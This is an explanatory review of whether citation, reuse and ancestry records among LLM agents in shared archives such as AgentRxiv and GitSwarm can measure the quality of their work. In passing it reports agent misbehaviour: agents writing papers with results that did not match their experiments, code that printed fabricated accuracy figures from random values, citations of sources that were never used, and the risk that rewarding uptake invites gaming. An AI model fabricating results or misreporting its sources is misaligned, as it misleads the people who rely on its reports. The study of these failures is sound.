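# Citation and Reuse Among LLM Agents as a Signal of Output Quality

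## What it means for one agent to use another's work

An agent is a language model set up to act over many steps, using tools and reading and writing files. Agents that work on related problems often leave one another pieces of work, called artifacts, such as papers, proofs, code commits (saved changes to a body of code), experiment logs and skill files with instructions for some task. Later agents cite some artifacts, build on some and ignore the rest. This citing and reuse is called uptake. Because uptake accumulates during ordinary work, it might serve as a measure of quality that needs no appointed judge. Such a measure is attractive because agents can produce so much work. *AiraXiv* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one automated research system that can generate more than 100 papers in about ten days.

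Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, describe a shared archive where agents post papers and search for those of other agents. The best method from their first experiment prompted a small model to follow several lines of reasoning on the same problem and pool their confidence signals. It raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 70.2% to 78.2%. Three other agents that find the paper describing this method might respond differently. One might list it as related work in a paper on a different subject. Another might run the code, see a gain on its own problems, and publish a new method that builds on it, citing the source. The third might read the paper closely, suspect that the gain is peculiar to one set of problems, and decide not to use the method.

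A citation counter would show two citations, from agents that did quite different things, and nothing from the agent that examined the paper most carefully. Better records would distinguish these cases. Both citing agents left a declared citation, a statement that their work drew on the artifact. Execution logs can add traced use, which is evidence that a later agent opened, ran or adapted an artifact. Here they would show that one agent ran and adapted the code, while the rejecting agent only opened the paper. Opening is therefore weak evidence of approval. All three agents also had an exposure, an occasion when the archive showed them an artifact they could have used. Without a log of exposures or of what agents open, an agent that rejected the paper looks the same as one that never saw it.

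### Judgment, vote and uptake

The rejecting agent could have recorded a stated judgment by writing a review or giving a score. In human peer review, the familiar form of stated judgment, a few experts in the field report to an editor on a manuscript's soundness and interest, and the editor decides whether to publish it. *Frozen Footprints* (2008), a paper on measuring research, calls this practically unfeasible for large sets of papers, such as all those by a large department.

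Models can supply judgments too. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares outputs. A reward model learns from preferences to score outputs numerically, and developers often use it to train other models. Both differ from external checks, which are tests whose results don't depend on a model's opinion. Examples include proof checkers, measurements on data held out from training, and unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare the result with the correct one.

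A vote carries less information than a review because it only names a preferred candidate. *GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta, et al., 2026) records votes separately from uptake. Its agents share one code repository, and each contribution must list the earlier ones that informed it. An agent that thinks a candidate should be the final answer files a separate nomination. The agents see a status page with a note that votes are not evidence of correctness.

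Uptake might be better evidence than a vote or a review because an agent that uses a source risks its own result on it. A reviewer may lose nothing by praising a broken method, but an agent that builds on one uses up its computing budget and may lower its own accuracy figure. Its run also tests the method, in a small way, under new conditions, which reading the paper does not. This argument depends on how the agent's result is then evaluated. An external check will tend to expose a bad foundation. If the only check is an LLM judge that favors confident prose, the agent risks much less and could build on a false result without being penalized.

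*Frozen Footprints* reproduces a list of influences on human citers that includes utility and quality but also flattery, convention, personal antipathy and the copying of other people's references. *Citation Statistics* (2009) separates citations that acknowledge an intellectual debt from rhetorical ones, which merely carry on a scientific conversation. Agents also cite because they are told to. Schmidgall and Moor had their agents review five papers from the archive for each new paper, and a GitSwarm agent cannot publish without filling in the field for its sources.

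Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, measured how often citations support the cited work, contrast with it or only mention it. They took 1,746 papers from 2025 conferences on language processing, masked every sentence that contained a citation, and had six language models write replacements using references the models chose. An LLM judge then labelled the human and machine sentences, and its labels agreed reasonably well with the majority of three human annotators (a score of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Of the human citations, 21% supported the cited work, 19% contrasted with it and 60% only mentioned it. The models produced fewer contrasting citations, between 10.7% and 17.2%.

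This makes it harder to count citations as approval, because the models replaced some of the criticism with support instead of just omitting it. Where the human author had written a contrasting sentence, the models wrote a supporting one in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases, so endorsements rose even though nobody's opinion of the work had changed. The finding is limited evidence about agents in an archive. The models, among them GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are no longer current, and they were filling gaps in other people's papers. An agent that has just run somebody's code has more information to use when it writes the citation.

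A lack of reuse is even harder to interpret. *The Wisdom of Citing Scientists* (2013) points out that we could consider an uncited publication not particularly useful only if we knew that many people had read it. Work that goes unnoticed is unlikely to be cited, whatever its quality.

### What quality can mean

"Quality" here covers at least four properties, and an artifact can have any of them without the others. Correctness is whether its claims are true or its code works as described, regardless of what readers think. Usefulness is how much it contributes to later work. Importance is how much its result matters to the larger question. Fluency covers the features of presentation, such as polish, length and confidence, that make an artifact persuasive whether or not it is correct.

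Academics who try to define quality in human research usually settle on rigour, originality and significance, and tend to leave citations out, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025). *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) explains that citations best reflect impact on science, so counts may undervalue work whose strength is its rigour or novelty. An older tradition was more hopeful about citations. The sociologist Cole, quoted in *How to evaluate individual researchers working in the natural and life sciences* (2013), found them satisfactory as long as high quality means "research that other scientists find useful in their current work". Citation counts are unlikely to be far wrong about quality in that sense, but they aren't evidence of whether the work is true.

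Traag (2022) argues in *Citation models and research evaluation* that the field's fundamental problem is that nobody can observe research quality. The problem is smaller for some of agents' work, because a proof checker or a held-out measurement can show whether an artifact is correct, though not whether it is important. One can then compare the artifact's correctness with how often other agents use it.

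GitSwarm's histories show that agents can reject correct work. In one run, agents were trying to improve a language model that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly. One agent proposed a better component for feeding the input into this loop, but the swarm rejected it after a test on 128 examples. Other agents later retested it on 512 examples and confirmed the improvement on the full development set, and the component became part of the best model. The 128-example test had put five of twelve pairs of models in the wrong order, while the 512-example test misordered one. If the search had ended before the retest, the record would have contained a sound proposal that no agent had used.

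The opposite happened in a run on another design, the Residual Matrix Transformer. An agent tried to make the model use its memory of the previous token (a word or fragment of a word), but the attempt failed. Another agent returned to the idea 49.5 hours later and extended it to several preceding tokens, and the resulting mechanism entered the final model. The first agent's design had failed, but the record of the failure could still be accurate. A count of uses would not show whether the later agent relied on the design or the record.

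Work can also be correct but have little value. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) gives the example of someone who explains part of a neural network by listing all its weights and computations. The list is accurate, but researchers value it far less than an insight into how the network performs its function. Du and Chung ran Station, a simulated research community in which agents choose their own directions and build on one another's papers. They asked an author of a published human study on the same question to rate 24 of the agents' research proposals, all outside that study's findings. The author gave 75% of them a 1 or a 2 out of 5 because they dwelt on minor details. This was only one rater, who may have favoured the study's own approach, but the result points to a risk in judging work by its uptake. If a community of agents prefers easy questions,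 they may cite one another's answers heavily, and the citation count will reflect that shared preference.

Fluency is the property most likely to be mistaken for the others. Some papers in AgentRxiv contained plausible results that did not match their experiments, and a reader could not have detected this from the text alone. Schmidgall and Moor reported accuracy figures only after people had checked the code and output by hand. They suspect that the writing stage was partly responsible. A model scored the draft reports by the criteria of a machine-learning conference and the top-scoring draft was selected, which probably favoured drafts that claimed better numbers.

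### When the measure becomes a target

That suspicion is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well when it becomes a target. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between a hidden objective and a measurable proxy, which can result from selection, intervention or deliberate manipulation.

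In 2011 Italy introduced rules that tied key steps in an academic career to quantitative indicators. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) tracks inwardness, the share of a country's citations that come from within that country. In the years after the reform, Italy's inwardness rose to the highest in the G10, a group of large economies. A later comparison, *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, also finds that Italy was the only G10 country with an anomalous trend, but dates the start of the divergence to 2010. The timing makes the rules a likely cause but does not prove it. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who read the extra citations as a sudden improvement in Italian science would have been mistaken.

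This need not happen while agents cite only to keep track of their sources. But Shah and colleagues propose, as a natural next step, using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to encourage contributions whose value emerges through later work. If the reward were uptake itself, uptake would become a literal target, and training would favour work that attracts citations, whether or not the work is sound.

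### From citation indexes to archives for agents

People traced work through its later users before there were computers. American lawyers have had *Shepard's Citations* since 1873, which lists under each court case the later decisions and publications that refer to it. Garfield (1955), in *Citation Indexes for Science*, proposed the same for research, first so that scholars could look up who had criticised a paper before relying on it. He also thought the index could help historians measure an article's influence, which he called its "impact factor". As a trial, he searched more than 500 articles in one journal for references to a famous paper by Hans Selye on how the body adapts to stress. He found 23, several of which listed the paper without mentioning it in the text.

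Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, applied citation counting to the web, where links to a page give "some approximation of a page's importance or quality". PageRank, the ranking method in their search engine Google, refined the count by weighting some links more than others. Bensman (2013), in *Eugene Garfield, Francis Narin, and PageRank*, regards PageRank as a more technical continuation of Garfield's theory.

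Archives for agents followed, starting in 2025. AgentRxiv was among the first, and *aiXiv* (2025) added automatic review for proposals and papers by AI systems. AiraXiv serves both human and AI authors, treats its AI reviews as feedback, and leaves quality control to the community of readers. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) argues that agents should exchange structured artifacts instead of prose papers, which would make it easier for a later agent to run the work as well as cite it.

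Garfield expected scholars to look up the citing papers and read them. An agent that relies on a citation count skips that step. Can the record of what agents cite, run and build on distinguish correct work from work that is merely fluent? Can it do so reliably enough to be used alongside peer review and reward-model scoring, even when some agents have reason to inflate it?

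## How use is recorded, and what the records show

Declared citations are the easiest record of use to collect, because the citing agent writes them. Use traced through execution logs is stronger evidence that an agent drew on an artifact, but someone has to keep the logs and decide which actions count as use. A third record is ancestry, the set of earlier artifacts that a result builds on, directly or through others. Ancestry connects use to an outcome, because it identifies the work behind the answer that a group of agents finally chose.

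GitSwarm, which researchers at Meta and several universities released in October 2026, keeps all three records. The researchers' figures make it possible to compare them on the same runs.

### The GitSwarm repository

In GitSwarm, many copies of the same model, called workers, work on one problem. They share a Git repository, which links each commit to its parent, the commit it started from. No central planner hands out tasks, so each worker looks through the existing commits and decides what to do. It ends its turn by publishing one new commit, nominating an existing one as the final answer, or abstaining because it has nothing useful to add. Software checks that each commit has the required form, but not that the work is correct.

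Workers must list every earlier commit they relied on, including the parent, in a field called `informed_by`. Parent links alone would miss much of the borrowing, since a worker may start from one branch (a line of development) and take an idea from another. The listed sources make up the contribution graph, a network in which an arrow runs from each contribution to every later one that lists it as a source. Shah and colleagues trace the ancestry of the selected answer by following the arrows backwards from it to the beginning of the run.

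Nominations stay outside the graph, so they do not change a candidate's ancestry. A nominating worker must compare the candidates and write a rationale, which takes more effort than upvoting on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The candidate with the most nominations becomes the final answer. Each nomination applies to one exact commit, so even a small repair creates a new candidate and can split the support.

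Shah and colleagues compared this nomination procedure with a central selector, a single worker that picks the final answer from the existing candidates. They used nine programming tasks with 50 workers each and repeated the experiment three times. The central selector averaged 64.4%, nomination 62.1%, and a final worker that merged candidates into a new answer 58.2%. Results for the first two methods varied by about two points between repeats, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. It also provides no evidence that many workers' votes select better answers than a single selector.

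The main measurements of reuse come from two benchmarks. In ProgramBench, workers rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that they can run but not read. In IMOProofBench-Advanced, they write proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. With GPT-5.5 workers, GitSwarm averaged 79.4% on 50 ProgramBench tasks, compared with 65.1% for a single agent that the experimenters kept prompting to continue, and it solved all 30 proof problems. Some simpler methods also solved all the proof problems, so that result does not show an advantage for sharing work.

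| Record | Measure | Programming | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared citation | Workers' turns that cited earlier work | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Declared citation | Contributions that later workers built on | 94.7% | 44.4% |
| Traced use | Optional artifacts that later workers actively reused | 79.9–82.5% | 172 of 759 computational probes (23%) |
| Ancestry | Share of the contribution graph behind the selected answer | 81.6–92.6% | 21.3–33.0% |

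### What declared citations count

Later workers built on 94.7% of the programming contributions but only 44.4% of the proof contributions. Workers keep adding to a program until the end of a run, and the version they select typically appears 93% to 98% of the way through. The selected proof typically appears within the first 9% to 18% of the run, and most workers then compare and nominate proofs instead of extending them. A sound alternative proof can go uncited simply because the group already has one, and nothing suggests that the programming work was twice as good as the proof work.

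Some of these citations are weak evidence of approval. Each worker must cite its parent commit, and is instructed to choose as parent the commit that is the most convenient starting point. That citation may therefore show only that the parent's files were convenient to start from.

Workers also cited negative results often. In the run on a looped transformer, a model with repeated layers, workers later cited 74% of the negative results on architecture. In the first 24 hours of a run on NanoChat, a small language model, workers labelled 709 of 1,258 research commits as negative, and later commits in that period cited 497 of the 709 (70.1%).

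In the NanoChat run, for example, a worker gave the model a separate table for sequences of three tokens, and the model got slightly worse. About 21 hours later, another worker cited this failure, reused its method of indexing the sequences, and stored them in a table shared with two-token sequences. A third worker enlarged the shared table and produced the best model of the first 24 hours. Here too, a citation count would not show that the first worker's report was useful even though the design failed. In the looped-transformer run, the most cited commits also included measurement tools and control experiments, which helped workers compare designs but were not better designs themselves.

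Other uses leave no citation. About one in six programming workers abstained after finding that equivalent work already existed or was under way. That work was useful because it saved them from duplicating it, but abstaining workers publish no commit, so the graph doesn't record the use. The records also miss dependencies when workers mistype identifiers. The best looped-transformer model has 89 commits among its declared dependencies, or 98 if the mistyped identifiers are corrected.

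### Whether the source was used, and whether it supports the claim

A larger worry is that an agent may cite an artifact it did not use. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model used the source to produce the claim. A model that recalls an answer from its training, then attaches a document that happens to confirm it, gives a correct but unfaithful citation. Nobody can detect this from the model's inputs and outputs alone, so the study examines the model's internal computation.

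*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) measured how often systems that retrieve documents to answer questions cite sources they did not use. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful in this way. The paper also compared an ordinary model with three search agents trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents cited unused sources about as often as the original model, one of them slightly more often. Rewarding an agent for good results therefore may not make its citations more faithful.

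In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of eight papers and asked for a research idea. They then removed one paper at a time, kept the text of the idea fixed, and measured how much the model's probabilities for each next token changed. They used the average change across a part of the idea, such as its motivation or method, as the measure of the removed paper's influence on that part. In 79.3% of ideas, only one or two of the eight papers ranked as the most influential for any of the four parts.

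When asked afterwards for its sources, the model listed the most influential paper for 78% of the parts. Some of that agreement reflects a general tendency to name the same papers, since a list written for a different idea based on the same eight papers included the most influential one 53% of the time. The models' lists are therefore informative about influence, but incomplete. One model proposed a method from a paper that had 83% of the measured influence and left that paper off its list. Other mismatches were near ties, with two papers' shares differing by a tenth of a percentage point.

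The measure's correlation with human ratings of influence was only 0.45, though human raters agreed with one another even less, at 0.36. Wang and colleagues also found that the first of eight papers displayed received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the influence, depending on the model, even after they shuffled the order. An equal share would be 12.5%. Longer abstracts also had more influence, while relevance to the topic had no clear effect. If position has a similar effect in archives, the order of search results will partly determine which artifacts agents use.

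A source can also shape an agent's text without supporting its claims. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models searched the web and wrote reports on research questions. A program matched each citation to the sentences it covered and fetched the cited page, and an LLM judge decided whether the page supported the claims in those sentences. For the frontier models tested, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The pages supported the claims in only 39% to 77% of cases.

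Letting agents search more made their citations less reliable. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and the pages were relevant. These models are no longer the newest, and the scoring was strict. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and counted uncertain cases as failures. The true rates may be somewhat higher, but strict scoring is unlikely to explain such a steep fall. This matters for counting citations because the agents that search most, and perhaps cite most, may also give the least reliable citations.

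### What execution logs add

Execution logs avoid some of these problems because they record what an agent did. Shah and colleagues distinguish three degrees of traced use. An artifact is accessed if a later worker reads or searches it. It is actively reused if the worker runs or adapts a script, or draws on a document in a new contribution. It is linked to the winner if that contribution belongs to the selected answer's ancestry.

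The use rate varies greatly depending on which of these degrees counts as use. In the proof runs, workers left 759 computational probes, which are scripts that test a mathematical idea by calculation. Later workers opened 583 of them (77%) and ran or adapted 172 (23%) while citing the source. 52 (7%) fed into contributions behind the selected proof.

Opening an artifact is also weak evidence of its quality because workers open some kinds of artifact almost every time. GitSwarm requires each contributor to leave a file of its reasoning and a file assessing its own work. Later workers opened these files in 98% to 99% of the cases where they could have. That is good evidence that workers read the record, but it hardly helps to separate good notes from bad ones.

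Requiring active reuse has the opposite fault, because it misses some artifacts that helped. A worker may open a probe, see from its output that an approach can't succeed, and move on without running anything. The probe then counts only as opened, even though it saved the worker from trying that approach. Active reuse also depends partly on citation. An optional artifact qualifies only if the later worker also cites the commit that produced it, so uncited use of these artifacts isn't counted.

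Logs can also show which artifacts an agent had a chance to use. In programming runs with 100 workers, the last ten workers had about 72 candidate commits available, but each opened only about six, chosen using summaries and declared dependencies. A missing citation to one of the unopened commits is therefore not a judgment of its quality.

In human-made software, declarations and traces can differ widely. *ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for dependencies among 51 frameworks for building agents by comparing each framework's list of required packages with what its code imports. Of the 54 dependencies found, 6 appeared in both places, 40 only in the code, and 8 only in the list. Someone who relied on the lists would have missed most of the real dependencies and counted some that did not exist. GitSwarm's mandatory field should prevent many such omissions, but it can't prevent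 false entries.

Even an import may overstate use. Huang and colleagues asked coding models to build agents with each framework, and found that some produced a thin wrapper, a program that imports the framework but uses little of what it offers. Depending on what reference material the models had, between 28% and 40% of the generated agents both passed the tests and made genuine use of the framework. The rest included agents that failed the tests, so not all of them were thin wrappers. A log that recorded only imports would count the thin wrappers the same as agents that made genuine use of the framework.

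Logs can also record work that never took place. In AgentRxiv, an automatic repair step sometimes removed errors from the agents' code by replacing the core of the method with a placeholder. Schmidgall and Moor found programs that printed realistic output but contained no research code, for example by using random values to determine an accuracy figure. People therefore had to inspect the code as well as the output logs. A trace of a later agent running such a program shows that the program was used, but not that it does what its paper describes.

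### What ancestry adds

In programming, the selected answer's ancestry covers an average of 81.6% to 92.6% of the contribution graph, depending on the number of workers. Parent links account for only about a quarter of the graph. Most of the rest comes from `informed_by` entries that connect different branches, so an ordinary Git history would not have recorded most of the declared borrowing.

Ancestry is a poor filter for programming work because almost every contribution is an ancestor of the winner. The contributions left out may also have had less chance to be built on. In one run, where workers rebuilt the video tool FFmpeg, the winner's ancestry covered 83.7% of the graph. Most of the commits outside it came late, when few workers remained to build on them.

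Ancestry covers a smaller share of the graph in the proof runs, 21.3% to 33.0%, but it leaves out work that mattered. A critique that exposes an error in a rival proof can decide which proof wins without becoming part of the winner's ancestry. Shah and colleagues therefore warn against treating proof work outside the ancestry as useless.

In the looped-transformer run, the final model reached a loss (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 3.187, against 3.265 for the original. Its code comes almost entirely from a line of six commits, of which only the first changes the code. Its declared dependencies span 89 commits, because workers also cited experiments, measurement tools and the scores of a rival design. In one of the six commits, a worker wrongly rejected the winning component after the 128-example test, writing that it "should not be promoted". An artifact can therefore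 be a direct ancestor of the best result even when its main conclusion is wrong.

Ancestry also depends on how the group selects its winner. In GitSwarm's architecture research, the winner was the model with the best measured performance, which is an external check. In the proof and programming runs, it was the candidate with the most nominations. If workers agreed on a flawed proof, all the work it built on would be credited for its selection.

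### How much a reuse mark can reveal

The reuse rate sets a limit on how informative reuse can be. Suppose that an archive marks each artifact "reused" or "not reused", and that a share *p* of the artifacts gets the first mark. The average information in the mark, called its entropy, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits per artifact. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. For GitSwarm's programming runs, *p* is 0.947. The first term is then about 0.07 and the second about 0.22, which gives a total of about 0.30 bits. For the proof runs, *p* is 0.444 and the total is about 0.99 bits.

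These figures are upper limits, because the mark can't carry more information about correctness than it carries in total. About 5 of every 100 programming contributions go unused. If 20 of the 100 contain a serious error, treating lack of reuse as a warning would catch at most 5 of those 20, even if workers never passed over a sound contribution.

A mark can have a high information limit and still tell us nothing about quality. If each artifact were marked by coin flip, every mark would carry a full bit, but it would be unrelated to the artifact. In the proof runs, much of the available 0.99 bits may reflect whether a contribution came before or after the group had settled on a proof.

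The limit also depends on how use is defined. If a proof probe gets the mark only when a later worker runs or adapts it, the limit is about 0.77 bits. If the probe must also feed into the winner, the limit falls to about 0.36 bits, because so few probes qualify. In programming, a mark for belonging to the winner's ancestry can carry between about 0.38 and 0.69 bits. An archive can exceed these limits by counting or weighting uses, which distinguishes a commit with thirty uses from a commit with one. The extra information helps only if the higher counts go to better work.

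### Whether the earlier work caused the later success

None of these records shows that a source caused the later success. An agent that cited, ran and adapted an artifact might have done just as well without it. Shah and colleagues say they can tell from their logs that workers inspected and reused earlier work, but not how much this improved the results. They suggest resuming matched runs from the same candidate with equal computing budgets, and giving only some of the runs access to the earlier research. This test could be extended by removing one artifact at a time to measure counterfactual credit, the difference a single artifact makes to the result.

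AgentRxiv, from March 2025, was an early test of this kind for a whole archive. Its agents work in simulated laboratories, where they review literature, run experiments and write papers. Once a laboratory uploads a paper, the others can retrieve it immediately. The search tool represents each paper and query as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and returns the papers closest to the query. It ranks them by similarity, not by earlier use or any measure of quality.

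In the main experiment, one laboratory wrote 40 papers in sequence to make a small model more accurate on the MATH-500 problems. For each new paper, it reviewed five of its own earlier papers and five from a public archive of human research. Its best method reached 78.2% accuracy. When Schmidgall and Moor repeated the procedure without the agent-written papers, accuracy levelled off at 73.4% and 73.8% after about ten papers.

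Access to earlier papers probably helped. The gap of more than four points amounts to 22 to 24 problems out of 500. The reported figures are the laboratory's best scores on those same 500 problems, so luck probably raised them somewhat, both with and without access to earlier papers. But three more runs of the sequential design averaged 77.4%, which suggests that the first result was not just luck. The winning method also raised the small model's scores on other benchmarks, including from 74.9% to 81.6% on medical exam questions.

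This doesn't show that the most used papers were the best ones. The experiment switched the whole collection on or off, so most of the laboratory's gain might have come from one or two good papers, or from knowing which ideas it had already tried. Papers also became available on upload, so a later agent could have read and cited one with invented results before any person checked it.

### Reused, popular and reusable

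How likely an artifact is to be reused also depends on how its author packages it. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 138,133 public skill files. A skill file contains a short description, which an agent reads when it starts up, and fuller instructions, which it loads when a task seems to need them. The study tested each file with 31 automated checks based on the official specification and on common advice about safety and good practice, and found at least one defect in 91.8% of the files.

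The checks behind the 92% figure count a leaked password and a repeated title as one defect each, and the repeated title alone affects 44.3% of files, so the figure is not a failure rate. Zhang and colleagues did not run agents on tasks to see which defects did harm, but they did test whether an agent could find the skills. They ran a simple word-matching search over the descriptions in 20,000 files, with queries based on each skill's own metadata. The search returned the right skill first 88.5% of the time when its description had no defects, and 82.6% of the time when it had some. With harder queries, based only on names and file paths, the rates were 26.7% and 24.3%. The differences are modest, and the models that choose skills in real systems may cope better with poor descriptions. Still, some sound skills will go unused because agents don't find them.

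Popularity was only a partial guide to these defects. Developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, can star projects they like. Among 2,406 skills from repositories with at least 10,000 stars, only 419 (17%) had no detected defect, though that was about twice the rate in the whole collection. A star also applies to the whole repository, and many people probably starred these projects for their main software and never opened the skill files.

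Stars and downloads can also diverge, because they record different acts. Huang and colleagues track them separately for the agent frameworks, along with the number of other repositories that depend on each one. Three of the 51 frameworks are not in the main public index of Python packages, so they have no downloads there, however many stars they collect. Conversely, a package can gain downloads without being used. Eight of the dependencies that frameworks declare are never imported, but installing one of those frameworks still installs the unused package and adds to that package's download count.

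## Turning records of use into a quality score

Two archives with identical records of use can rank the same artifacts differently if they score the uses differently. Suppose that artifacts C and D build on artifact A, and both pass an external check. Artifacts E, F and G build on artifact B, but only E passes. Counting uses ranks B above A, three to two, but a score based on whether the later artifacts passed the check ranks A above B.

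The scores also need different data. A count needs only a list of uses, but weighting each use by the standing of its user requires the whole network of links. Crediting a source with its users' success requires test results. Finding out what would have happened without the source usually requires new runs.

### Counts and exposures

The simplest score, n(a), is the number of later artifacts that use artifact a. It gives every use the same weight and assumes that all artifacts had the same chance of being used. But older artifacts have had longer to collect uses, and artifacts near the top of the search results have had more readers, so the count partly measures age and search position.

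An archive that logs exposures can correct for some of this by calculating a rate:

r(a) = n(a) / x(a)

Here x(a) is the artifact's number of exposures. If the archive showed A to 4 agents and B to 12, A's rate is 2/4 and B's is 3/12, so A moves ahead. If it showed A to 12 agents and B to 4, A's rate is 2/12 and B's is 3/4, so B's lead grows. Someone who sees only the use counts can't tell which case occurred.

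The rate depends heavily on what the archive counts as an exposure. Late workers in GitSwarm's programming runs opened only about one in twelve of the available commits, so counting only opened commits as exposures would make the average rate about twelve times as high as counting every available commit. But the stricter definition leaves out artifacts that a worker rejected after reading a summary.

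Rates are also comparable only between artifacts that the archive showed to agents with similar needs. A correct proof about prime numbers will have a low rate if the search tool keeps showing it to agents that are tuning neural networks. Neither the count nor the rate depends on whether the user succeeded, so F and G still count in B's favor.

### Weighting use by the standing of the user

PageRank gives a link more weight if it comes from a page that itself has a high score. Applied to artifacts, the usual formula is

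PR(a) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(u)/L(u)

The sum runs over every artifact u that uses a. N is the number of artifacts in the archive, L(u) is the number of sources that u uses, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The score reflects how often a reader would reach artifact a by following references at random and occasionally jumping to any artifact in the archive. Each artifact divides its influence equally among its sources, so one that lists fifty sources passes on little to each.

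The definition is circular, since every score depends on other scores. On the web, where pages can link to each other, a program starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they stop changing. Artifacts in a network like GitSwarm's contribution graph can only cite earlier work, so a program can calculate the scores in one pass from the newest to the oldest.

In the example, nobody has used C, D, E, F or G yet, so each has only the basic score of (1 − d)/N. If we call that score 1, and each of the five has a single source, A scores 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.7 and B is still first with 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55.

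The ranking changes if later agents favor the artifacts that use A. If ten new artifacts build on C alone, C's score rises to 9.5 and A's to about 9.9, well ahead of B. But if the ten build on F instead, B's score rises to about 10.8, even though F failed its check. PageRank assumes that popular work has well-chosen sources, so when popular work is wrong, the formula still passes credit to whatever it was built on.

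EigenTrust, published in 2003, applies similar reasoning to the participants in a peer-to-peer network instead of to documents. Each participant i divides its trust among the others, and T(i, j) is the share that it gives to participant j. The score of j is then

t(j) = Σ t(i) × T(i, j)

so trust from a trusted participant counts for more. Suppose that X and Y each give 60% of their trust to X, 30% to Y and 10% to Z, while Z gives 60% to Y, 40% to itself and nothing to X. A plain average puts X and Y level at 40%. The recursive formula gives X 51%, Y 34% and Z 14%, because the other two put little trust in Z, and Z's preference for Y therefore carries little weight.

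*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to measure how well language models fit a written set of values, such as kindness. Two models respond to the same prompt, and a third decides which response fits the values better, without knowing which models wrote them. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and if its preference flips with the order, the comparison counts as a tie. A statistical model uses many such comparisons to estimate how often each judge would pick each model's response as the best, and these estimates fill the table of trust. The scores agreed closely with human judgments. The method could also recover the models' ranking on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, without the correct answers.

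In *PRD*, Li, Patel and Du (2023) propose Peer Rank, a simpler version of the same idea. Models answer the same questions and compare each other's answers in pairs. At first every reviewer has equal weight. Each model's win rate then becomes its weight as a reviewer, and the calculation repeats until the weights settle. Before each round, a rescaling step sets the weakest reviewer's weight to zero. The method brought the rankings closer to those of human annotators. It also reduced the effect of models favoring their own answers, since the other reviewers' scores partly offset that bias.

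Both methods assume that a model that does well at a task also judges it well. Chang and colleagues doubt that this holds for every trait. Plainspoken models, for example, may be no better than others at recognizing plain speaking, though kind models are probably better judges of kindness. The assumption is more plausible for science questions, and the GPQA result supports it.

That result is not much evidence for PageRank on an archive, which would assume that the agents behind widely used artifacts choose their sources well. An agent may have built a popular measurement tool on whichever commit was most convenient. The records are also different. Experimenters can have every judge compare every model, whereas agents in an archive choose what to open, and for most pairs of artifacts, no agent reads both. A judge states which response it prefers, while a link may record a criticism or a required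 parent. An agent that builds on an artifact does test it in a way that a judge reading a response does not, but PageRank ignores the outcome of that test.

### Crediting a source with its users' results

A score can use those outcomes directly. If s of the artifacts that build on a pass an external check and f fail, a natural score is the share that pass, s/(s + f). With so few cases the raw share is too extreme, since one successful user would earn an artifact a perfect score. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

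q(a) = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

An artifact with no users then scores 1/2, and one with a single successful user scores 2/3. In the example, A scores (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4 and B scores (1 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 2/5, so A comes first. The additions matter less as results accumulate.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) is the best test so far of whether descendants' results provide information about an artifact that its own score does not. The system starts with a coding agent that can edit its own code. Each edit produces a child agent, which can be edited in turn, forming a family tree. The agents attempt programming tasks that have automatic tests. The system pools the test results of each agent and all its descendants (its clade), scores the agent by the share of tests passed, and uses that score to decide which agent to modify next.

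For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution based on the agent's passes and failures, with one of each added. It then modifies the agent with the highest draw, which isn't always the one with the highest share of passes, so agents with few results still get a chance. With the tallies in the example, this method would pick A over B about 89% of the time at the start of a run, and more often as the budget ran down.

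Two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), use an agent's own test score to choose what to modify. Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared how well each approach predicted the best score reached by any of an agent's descendants. To keep the comparison fair, they excluded the agent's own results and the whole branch containing the best descendant from the clade score. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

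| Basis of the prediction | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks), weighted | Same, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Same, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants' results (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |
| Agent's own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Agent's own score (DGM) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |

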